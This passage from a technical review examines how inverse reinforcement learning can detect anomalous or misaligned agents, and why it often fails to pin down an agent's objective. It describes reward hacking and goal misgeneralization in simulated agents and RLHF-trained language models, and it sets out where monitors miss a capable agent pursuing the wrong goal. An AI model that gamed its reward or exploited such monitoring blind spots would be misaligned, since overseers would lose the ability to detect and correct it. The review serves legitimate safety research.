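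Combining the two parts of the training worked better than using either alone. On the lander's policy anomalies, training only to predict actions gave an F1 of 87.0%, training only to make values rise gave 14.9%, and training on both gave 99.8%. The learned values also resemble the true ones, at least in a simple taxi game where the researchers could calculate them. The correlation between learned and true values was 0.945 for expert trips but 0.745 for trips with six random actions, so the learned values are less accurate for the abnormal behavior that a detector is meant to flag.

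*OIL-AD* didn't compare its method with an IRL detector, so it doesn't settle whether values work better than rewards. The researchers also tuned every method for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies. The 2026 paper on rarity-gated context conditioning also applies offline imitation learning to ships.

### The same detectors with rarer anomalies

Precision figures from these studies are not directly comparable because the share of anomalies ranges from 5% to 50%. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published results, and the last column applies them to an anomaly rate of 1%.

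| Detector | Whose behaviour | Anomalies in test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in test | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Iyengar, with uncertainty rule | People carrying GPS devices | 5% | 81% | 20% | 18% | 4% |
| TRAP | Simulated software driver | 44% | 90% | 23% | 75% | 4% |
| Isolation forest in the TRAP study | Simulated software driver | 44% | 54% | 2.3% | 95% | 19% |
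| Yang and colleagues, positioning attack | Recorded vehicles | 50% | 96% | 8.7% | 92% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, collision-warning attack | Recorded vehicles | 42% | 97% | 4.1% | 94% | 19% |
| *OIL-AD*, detours | Taxi drivers | 14% | 84% | 4.1% | 77% | 17% |
| *OIL-AD*, detours | Ships | 9% | 64% | 16% | 29% | 4% |
| *OIL-AD*, poor flying | Trained lander agents | 5% | 100% | 0.02% | 99.6% | 98% |

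Oh and Iyengar's detector and TRAP have equal precision at the same base rate of anomalies. TRAP's precision was four times as high in its own test because anomalies made up a larger share of the cases there than in Oh and Iyengar's test.

The last row stands out, and it is the only one with agents trained by reinforcement learning to do the lander's task. Its false-positive rate of 0.02% means about one false alarm in 5,000 normal cases, so the estimate depends on very few errors. The test also used a simulator with no noise, a single normal policy and anomalous flights that scored about 220 points less than normal ones. At the other extreme, the ship case is probably closer to what an operator would face, because ships have many legitimate goals and the detector can't determine which one applies.

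### Comparing objectives directly

The detectors described so far flag conduct that is unusual under the normal objective, but they don't identify what the agent is pursuing instead. Lian, Kartal and colleagues (2023) try to identify that objective in *Anomaly Detection and Correction of Optimizing Autonomous Systems With Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider machines whose motion follows differential equations and whose controllers optimize an objective. A normal machine optimizes the accepted objective, while a misbehaving one may optimize what they call a renegade objective.

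Their method has three phases. In the training phase, IRL uses stored data to infer the normal system's objective and its "intention", meaning the control gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In the detection phase, IRL infers the objective and intention of the observed system, and the method compares them with the normal ones. In the correction phase, the anomalous system learns the normal objective and intention. The algorithms are model-free, so they work from recorded behaviour and don't need the equations of motion.

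A simple example shows how the comparison works. Let *x* be a drone's sideways distance from its course and *u* the sideways speed that the controller commands, so that d*x*/d*t* = *u*. The controller minimizes the total cost

∫ (*q* *x*² + *r* *u*²) d*t*

where *q* is the penalty for being off course and *r* the penalty for effort. The best controller for this cost is *u* = −*K* *x*, with a gain of *K* = √(*q*/*r*). If *q* is 4 and *r* is 1, the gain is 2 and the drone halves its error every 0.35 seconds. Suppose that somebody changes the controller so that effort costs four times as much. The gain falls to 1, and halving the error takes 0.69 seconds. An observer who records *x* and *u* can read the gain off as the slope between them, square it, and find that the ratio *q*/*r* has dropped from 4 to 1. The drone still returns to its course every time, so a check of where it ends up would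 find nothing wrong.

Noise can change the inferred objective even when the true objective stays the same. If gusts shift the measured gain from 2 to 1.9, for example, the inferred ratio drops from 4 to 3.6. Observing for longer reduces this error but delays detection. If one second of flight gives an estimate of the gain with a standard deviation of 0.5, a real change from 2 to 1.5 is no larger than ordinary variation. After 25 seconds of independent measurements, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, and the same change is five standard deviations.

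An alarm based on the weights alone could also be false, because doubling both penalties leaves the gain unchanged. Lian and colleagues include such false alarms in their classification, with separate categories for noise and for the objective. They also distinguish anomalies caused by noise, a changed objective function and a changed control gain, as well as abnormal behaviour. This is more useful to an operator than a single score, because a gust, a worn controller and a changed goal each call for a different response.

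They report that simulations and experiments on a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, verify the method. These tests show that the phases can work on a real type of aircraft, but not how many alarms would be right over thousands of ordinary flights, which we would need to know to compare the method with the scoring methods. A quadrotor is also a favourable case because a few weights describe its controller's objective. An agent with a neural network policy may not have an objective that can be described so compactly.

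*Drone's objective inference using policy error inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) has a similar aim but covers other people's drones, which may be dangerous. Its algorithm estimates a drone's hidden objective during the flight from its trajectory, using simple polynomial features that suit the limited memory of flight controllers. Lian and colleagues' correction phase would be of little use here because the observer cannot access the drone's controller. The trajectories come from cooperative sensors, which normally means the aircraft reports its own position, so a hostile operator could withhold or falsify the data.

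## When does behaviour fail to reveal the objective?

Lian and colleagues compare a system's inferred objective with the normal one. This comparison is informative only if behaviour determines the objective, which it rarely does. A reward of zero everywhere, the trivial solution in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, fits a perfect landing and a crash equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give another trivial solution, which assigns any positive reward to the action the agent takes in each state and zero to the others.

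An engineer would notice and discard either of these rewards. Other rewards look like real objectives and fit the behaviour just as well, but still contradict one another.

### Rewards that differ by a potential

A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the current state:

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

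Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Suppose a craft can be high (state A), low (state B) or landed (state C). At A and B it either hovers or descends to the next state, and the episode ends at C. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 10, for landing. The potential is 20 at B and 0 at A and C.

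| Step | Original reward | *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Descend from A to B | 0 | +18 | +18 |
| Hover at B | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Land, from B to C | +10 | −20 | −10 |

The original reward gives 10 for landing, while the shaped reward gives 18 for getting low and −10 for landing, but descending is the best choice under both. From A, two descents return 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the shaped one. From B, landing gives −10 under the shaped reward, but hovering forever gives −2 at every step, a discounted total of −20.

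Most of the added terms cancel because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. After *T* steps, only *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. The first term is zero here once the craft has landed and approaches zero if it hovers forever, while the second depends only on where the craft started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount from a given start, which is 0 from A and −20 from B.

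*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines two reward functions as equivalent if shaping and multiplication by a positive constant turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics. Adding any other term changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, but in a single fixed environment, rewards that are not equivalent can still fit the same behaviour.

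### What this does to an alarm

Two consequences for monitoring follow from this arithmetic, rather than from any experiment.

An operator who compares raw inferred rewards can get a false alarm when behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose IRL returns the original reward for last month's flights and the shaped reward for this month's. The flights are the same, but the inferred reward for landing has gone from +10 to −10, so the operator could wrongly conclude that the craft is now avoiding the ground.

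A score built from the reward at each step also depends on which of the equivalent rewards training returns. Oh and Iyengar's detector, for example, standardizes the reward of each step. In a normal descent the original rewards are 0 and 10, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so landing scores +1 and hovering at B scores −1. The shaped rewards for the same descent are 18 and −10, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 14. Landing now scores −1 and hovering at B about −0.4, so a normal landing looks more anomalous than hovering at B.

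Adding up the rewards of a whole flight removes most of this effect, but the total still shifts with the starting state. Gleave and colleagues simulated a point moving along a line towards a target, and compared the totals for the same episodes under two equivalent rewards, which have the same optimal policies. The correlation between the totals was only about 0.37 because the starting position varied. A lander that starts with a random push would have the same problem.

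If the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's long-term value, shaping does not change the likelihood of its choices. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the differences between actions, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same. In the example, both rewards give a craft at B a 65% chance of landing and a 35% chance of hovering for another step. The anomaly scores, −ln *P*, are 0.43 and 1.04 under either reward. This holds only if the operator calculates the values with the correct transition probabilities and discount factor.

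### How much one policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume that the agent maximizes its reward plus *λ* times the entropy of its choices, so it favours good actions but sometimes takes others. This assumption disposes of the zero reward, under which such an agent would choose at random. It does not dispose of the rest. For any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward *f* makes the observed policy *π* optimal and has *v* as its long-term value:

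*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* ln *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40 independent ones, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Ten numbers stay free, one for each state. Longer recordings do not help, since several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

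Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a randomly generated decision task of that size. They gave the learning algorithm the exact optimal policy and transition probabilities, then ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. Because the data had no sampling error, the mismatch came from the ambiguity.

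### Adding a second environment or discount factor

They then supplied a second policy, optimal for the same reward but with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. The algorithm recovered the true reward up to an added constant from all six starting points, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

The three-state example shows why a second discount factor helps. At 0.25, hovering at B forever incurs a total penalty of only 2 / 0.75, or about 2.7, under the shaped reward. An agent with that reward would hover instead of taking a penalty of 10 to land, whereas an agent with the original reward would still land. The two agents behave differently at any discount factor below 0.8.

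Different transition probabilities can do the same work. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies fix the reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- Both agents have the same reward, and each is optimal for its own environment and discount factor.
- The observer knows both policies and both sets of transition probabilities.
- The two problems differ enough that no adjustment of the long-term values, other than adding a constant, fits both.

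Two nearly identical environments may formally meet the last condition, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the inferred reward. Choosing the environments deliberately is more efficient. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an algorithm for an observer who can place the agent in any environment. The number of environments the algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

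An operator monitoring a deployed agent would struggle to meet the conditions. The operator usually has one policy, trained with one discount factor, and training another policy produces a different agent. Moving the lander into stronger gravity gives a second environment but not a second optimal policy, because a frozen network still applies the same rule. An agent that trained under many gravity settings and receives the current setting as an input would come closer to meeting the conditions.

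### Distances that ignore shaping

If the reward cannot be identified exactly, an operator can at least compare rewards while ignoring harmless differences, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists as scale, shift and shaping. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore all three.

EPIC starts by converting each reward to a standard form:

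*C*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[*γR*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. A potential that raises the first term lowers the average by the same amount, so shaping cancels out. In the three-state example, if the three states are equally likely and the original reward is 0 for moves the craft cannot make, the original and shaped rewards both give 2.0 for the descent from A to B and 5.7 for the landing.

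EPIC then takes the correlation *ρ* between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − *ρ*) / 2)

Under EPIC, equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and exactly opposite ones are at distance 1. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 for the equivalent rewards on the line, which had looked very different when compared by their totals.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret, the reward an agent loses by optimizing the wrong function. Regret is at most 16*K*‖*R*‖ × distance / (1 − *γ*), where ‖*R*‖ is the typical size of the rewards. *K* is at least 1 and grows when the comparison set underrepresents transitions that the optimal policies make. This bound is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, regret can never exceed 2 / (1 − *γ*), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1 / (8*K*),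 which is at most 0.125.

The choice of transitions matters more in practice. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues built a deceptive reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a single spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes, but 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random routes. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly. A log of normal flights resembles the expert's routes, so an operator who compares objectives only on that log could miss such a difference.

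Widening the set creates another problem. EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that their values are inaccurate. Some of those transitions may be physically impossible. If two rewards share huge values on impossible transitions, their correlation is close to 1 even if they disagree about every physically possible transition. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", which means roughly that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. The earlier guarantee still holds, because huge values also make ‖*R*‖ huge.

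### Separating the objective from competence

Even the full set of equivalent rewards is correct only if the operator knows how the agent turns an objective into actions. The identification results assume that the agent chooses well, apart from random lapses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models an agent as a reward function and a planner, the process that converts the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

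If nothing is assumed about how an agent plans, any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward. For example, a lander that always settles to the left of the pad may be saving fuel competently, or aiming for the pad with a consistent bias to the left. It may even be trying to avoid the left side and choosing the worst action for that goal every time.

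Observing an agent in more environments may not reveal its objective. An agent that maximizes *R* and one that minimizes −*R* behave identically in every environment, so no behavioural experiment can distinguish them.

Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour may not recover the true objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the opposite objective explains the behaviour about as simply as the true one. Some of the simplest explanations are degenerate, such as an agent that greedily collects a reward for doing whatever it does. These results depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann restrict them to languages that can express such basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that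 a sensible account of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones, citing evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that behaviour alone cannot supply, namely beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They are writing about people, whereas the operator of a trained agent has other evidence, including the training code and a record of the agent's scores, so assuming rough competence is more defensible. That assumption can still be wrong. The anomalous landers in the *OIL-AD* test simply flew badly, and an operator who assumed they were competent would have had to invent an objective that their bad landings served.

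In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask whether a slightly wrong model of behaviour gives a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one, and derive the conditions under which the standard models tolerate an error. They also review earlier evidence. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a wrong list of the agent's options can be catastrophic. For example, if a safety controller blocks the left engine and the operator doesn't know, then whenever that engine doesn't fire, the agent seems to have chosen not to fire it.

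### How a worn motor can look like a changed goal

The operator's model of the environment can also be wrong. The drone that corrects a sideways error *x* by commanding a speed of −2*x* implies a ratio of 4 between the penalty for error and the penalty for effort. If a worn motor delivers half of the commanded speed, an outside observer sees a speed of −*x* and infers a ratio of 1, just as they would if someone had quadrupled the penalty for effort.

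Recording commands instead of movement avoids the mistake in this simple system, where the best gain is the same however weak the motor. It is not enough in general. Suppose a lander chooses between firing its engine and coasting. Fuel for one burst costs 1 unit of reward, and a burst with a healthy engine improves the expected future by 3. With *λ* = 1, subtracting Cao and colleagues' formula for coasting from the one for firing gives

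ln [*π*(fire) / *π*(coast)] = future benefit − fuel cost

The result is 2 for a healthy engine, so the agent fires 88% of the time in this state. Wear then reduces the benefit of a burst to 2.1. An agent that adapts fires 75% of the time, while a frozen policy still fires 88% of the time. The operator infers the fuel cost by subtracting the observed log-ratio from the benefit that the operator's model predicts:

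| | Model assumes a healthy engine | Model includes the wear |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Policy adapted to the wear | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The agent's true fuel cost is 1 in all four cases. If the agent has adapted to the wear but the operator doesn't know about it, the agent seems to have become almost twice as reluctant to burn fuel. If the policy is frozen but the operator has updated the model, the agent seems to have stopped caring about fuel. The model therefore has to describe the conditions for which the policy is optimal, which may not be the current ones.

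An operator can guard against this by running a transition model such as PEDM alongside the comparison of objectives. If the transitions have changed as well, the hardware needs checking before the operator concludes that the goal has changed. Skalse and Abate also cite an IRL algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021) that is designed to tolerate errors in the assumed dynamics.

### Does a detector need the true reward?

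One could reply that a detector doesn't have to recover the agent's reward, because it needs only a score that separates normal from abnormal behaviour. Skalse and Abate similarly accept that, in imitation, a wrong reward does no harm as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour.

The reply holds when the agent stays in the environment where the operator recorded normal behaviour and the anomaly score is a likelihood. Every reward that fits the policy then gives the same action probabilities and therefore the same alarms. Even a degenerate reward for doing whatever the agent normally does would work, because it would flag every departure from normal behaviour.

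But a detector of that kind is an imitation detector, and Cao and colleagues show that IRL can easily become one. They consider a version of guided cost learning that includes the transition probabilities and lets the reward vary over time. With enough trajectories, it returns the true reward plus the expected change in long-term value. For their model agent, that sum is the log-probability of the chosen action, so scoring steps with it measures only how unusual each action is.

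The main argument for inferring a reward was that it still applies when the environment changes, but that is also when the differences between rewards that fit the same behaviour start to matter. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as A is reachable, both rewards lead to A, so behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable, a detector using the learned reward would flag a normal agent for going to B and accept one that went to C. The agent itself may also have learned the wrong order, and its behaviour would not show this until A became unreachable.

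A less obvious case is a grid with a cliff, where Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff. Both have the same best route when every move succeeds. When the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4. A detector that had learned Path from runs on a dry floor would treat this sensible detour as wasted reward.

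The reply also assumes that the score works on abnormal behaviour, where a learned reward has the least data behind it. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. The resulting policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, with average totals of −5.4 and −5.1 compared with −5.2, but new policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards averaged −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the original policies took but failed on others. They used simulated agents in one maze and did not test an anomaly detector, but a detector would have to score the same kind of unfamiliar transitions.

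## Can a detector catch a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal?

Most anomalies in the tests described so far made an agent's readings or movements unusual, or made it perform badly. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may show none of these signs. For example, a self-driving car might wait on the slip road of a busy motorway and never merge, because waiting earned it more reward in training. Its sensors are accurate, its brakes respond normally, and cars often wait there, so a detector that checks observations or transitions has nothing to flag.

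In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated agents that capably pursued the wrong goal, then tested whether detectors could identify them.

### How agents came to exploit faulty rewards

In the motorway simulation, the intended objective was short journeys without much acceleration. One of the trained objectives replaced journey time with the average speed of the traffic. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays where it is, the other 20 continue at 30 and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6. The reward is higher when the car stays where it is, even though its passenger never arrives. Researchers call this reward hacking.

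Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: motorway traffic, the response to a Covid outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured traffic on only part of the road. The researchers trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them separately on the true ones.

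They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, and also by training them for longer, letting them choose actions more precisely and giving them more accurate observations. Under five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. Tests of the smaller networks would have given no warning of this. Checking that the faulty reward rose and fell with the true one would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most cases.

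The Covid agents looked competent by most measures. Their reward did not include the political backlash against restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it tightened restrictions when the public could see few signs of infection, and the true reward penalized this.

### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

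The detection task, Polynomaly, covers five of the traffic and Covid cases. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found to earn an acceptable true reward, though not the highest possible. It must then classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the team excluded the ambiguous ones. Of the 74 that remained, 38 were problematic.

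The detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the Covid simulation.
2. At regular intervals, take the state it has reached and calculate the probability of each action under both policies.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Summarise the distances over the run by their mean or by their range, the largest minus the smallest.

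One of the distances is the Hellinger distance. For a finite set of actions, Pan and colleagues' version of it is

*H* = ½ Σₐ (√*P*(*a*) − √*Q*(*a*))²

where *P* and *Q* are the two policies' action probabilities in the same state. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they have no action in common. If the trusted policy would tighten restrictions with probability 0.1 and leave them alone with probability 0.9, and the unknown policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

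The mean and the range detect different kinds of deviation. A policy that differs by 0.4 on 5 steps out of 100 and agrees on the rest has a mean difference of 0.02 and a range of 0.4. A policy that differs by 0.2 on every step has a mean difference of 0.2 and a range of zero.

These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
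| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Covid, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task. The range detector did best on the two tasks where the mean detectors did worst, possibly because the policies in those tasks depart from the trusted one only at certain moments, such as the start of an outbreak. But it performed close to chance when the reward covered only part of the road. An operator would therefore need to know what was wrong with the reward to choose the right detector, and could then correct the reward instead.

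The samples are also very small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, and the two means ranked 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. The best F1 any of the three detectors reached on that task was 0.824, the same score an operator would get by flagging all ten policies.

Another weakness, which more data would not remove, is that these distances measure difference from the trusted policy rather than harm. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a policy that merged more smoothly would also differ from it and could set off the same alarm as one that never merged. Pan and colleagues offer the detectors as baselines for others to improve on. They add that if engineers use a detector to shape training, the agent will optimize against it, so the detector needs to remain reliable under that optimization.

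In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) later ran automated detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on a much larger sample of 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5% if a tenth of the episodes contained hacking, and about 22% if half did. The work has also appeared under the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, so these may not be its latest figures.

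### The wrong goal from a correct reward

The car on the slip road did what its reward encouraged, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which also ends the level.

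In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still handled the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified.

The detectors from earlier sections would be of limited use here. A detector that compares screen images might flag a coin in an unusual place, but it would raise the same alarm for an agent that collected the coin. A transition model would detect no anomaly, because running and jumping still work as usual. Even a detector that monitors the agent's own network could miss the change. Langosco and colleagues tested the network that estimates future reward on 950 images from different stages of a level.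 Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

More varied training largely prevents the problem. Agents were far more likely to go for the coin when it was randomly placed in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also collect coins elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different approach, in which the agent keeps learning on the altered levels without reward information. All of these methods change the agent, so they help engineers who already suspect which two goals the agent confused during training.

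### Which situations can separate the goals

On the training levels, an agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to reach the right-hand end can take exactly the same route, so more runs on these levels cannot show which goal the agent has. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity of rewards in IRL.

The ambiguity affects the monitor as well as the agent. Suppose an operator runs IRL on the training levels and gets the reward "go right". A detector that uses this reward would accept an agent that runs past the coin and could flag one that correctly turns back for it. If IRL returned "get the coin" instead, the alarms would be right only by luck, because the data support both rewards equally.

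Moving the coin helps distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that only runs right. Suppose the first collects the coin on 95% of altered levels, and the second touches it by accident on 30%. A single missed coin then raises the probability of "go right" from 50% to 93%, and a second raises it to 99.5%. A single collected coin raises the probability of "get the coin" from 50% to only 76%, because the coin may have been in the agent's path. To allow for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so they did not ignore it entirely.

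A test can distinguish between two goals only if they lead to different behavior in that test. Moving the coin does not show whether the agent's goal is to go right or to reach the wall at the end, since both goals lead past the coin. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits the goal of going right. But the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

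In one maze experiment, researchers gave an agent that had learned to find a yellow line a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, to separate colour from shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. In both experiments, someone had to think of the alternative goal before building the test.

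Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal check that uses the maximum-entropy model from IRL. It compares the probability of a trajectory if the agent was pursuing some reward with its probability if the policy had no goal. They tried it on a small grid where each square was a possible goal. For a policy that headed for the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 assuming a goal and 30 assuming none. Lower values mean a more probable trajectory, so the check classified the policy as goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route, and got lost from a new starting point, had a 7% probability of being goal-directed.

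This distinguishes a wrong goal from poor skill, which the *OIL-AD* test on badly flying landers could not do. But the check rated a policy with the right goal just as likely to be goal-directed. An operator still needs the true reward, or an estimate of the intended goal, to tell which policy has the wrong goal. The researchers also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

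### Recovering a reward from a language model's text

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use people's judgements to train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing longer answers because they tend to score well. Several groups have applied IRL to a language model's responses to try to recover what it learned to favour.

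In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so the researchers knew which reward IRL should recover. Their method learns a reward that scores non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

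That test was favourable because the pairs already contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, so somebody had to know which property to look for. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the smaller model's original training had gone badly. Even the good results did not identify a single objective, since eight reward functions with an F1 above 0.80 assigned quite different rewards to the same kinds of sentence. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on the pairs that a recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and report better results than earlier IRL methods on the same kind of task.

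In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single one. They compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from before the model was trained and one from after, and update the distribution over five rounds of data. Toxicity was again the known objective. For Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the recovered reward was higher for the trained model's response in 75% and 77% of pairs, and its AUROC for telling toxic from non-toxic text was 0.83 and 0.92. For helpfulness, which is harder to define, the AUROC was 0.70 for both models.

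The distribution narrowed greatly over the five rounds, but a narrow distribution can still be wrong, and pairwise accuracy did not improve. It was 76.0% with one round of inference and 75.2% with five. Training a new model on the recovered reward was a more demanding test. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the true reward.

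Bou and colleagues also tried to detect unusual inputs by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and testing which signal best identified the resulting text. The toxicity classifier was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58. The average recovered reward reached 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward across the distribution did best, at 0.86 to 0.88.

This looks like a success for IRL, but the variance may mostly be measuring unfamiliarity. The reward is a weighted sum of text features *φ*ᵢ, and each weight has its own variance *σ*ᵢ², so

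Var(*R*) = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ² *φ*ᵢ²

The features are standardized to mean zero, so if the *σ*ᵢ are similar, the variance is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the average text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and Mahalanobis distance, and present it as evidence that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. But the formula makes a high correlation likely whatever the objective is. They did not include Mahalanobis distance as a separate detector in their comparison, so it is unclear whether inferring a reward added anything.

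### Using a recovered reward to find hacked responses

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closest to an IRL detector for reward hacking in language models. They define the reward of a response *τ* to a prompt *x* by how much training changed its probability:

*R*(*x*, *τ*) = ln [*π*_trained(*τ* | *x*) / *π*_original(*τ* | *x*)] + constant

If training raised a response's probability from 2% to 10%, that response's reward is ln 5, or about 1.6, higher than the reward of a response whose probability stayed the same. In practice, a network learns the reward by identifying which response in each group of five came from the trained model.

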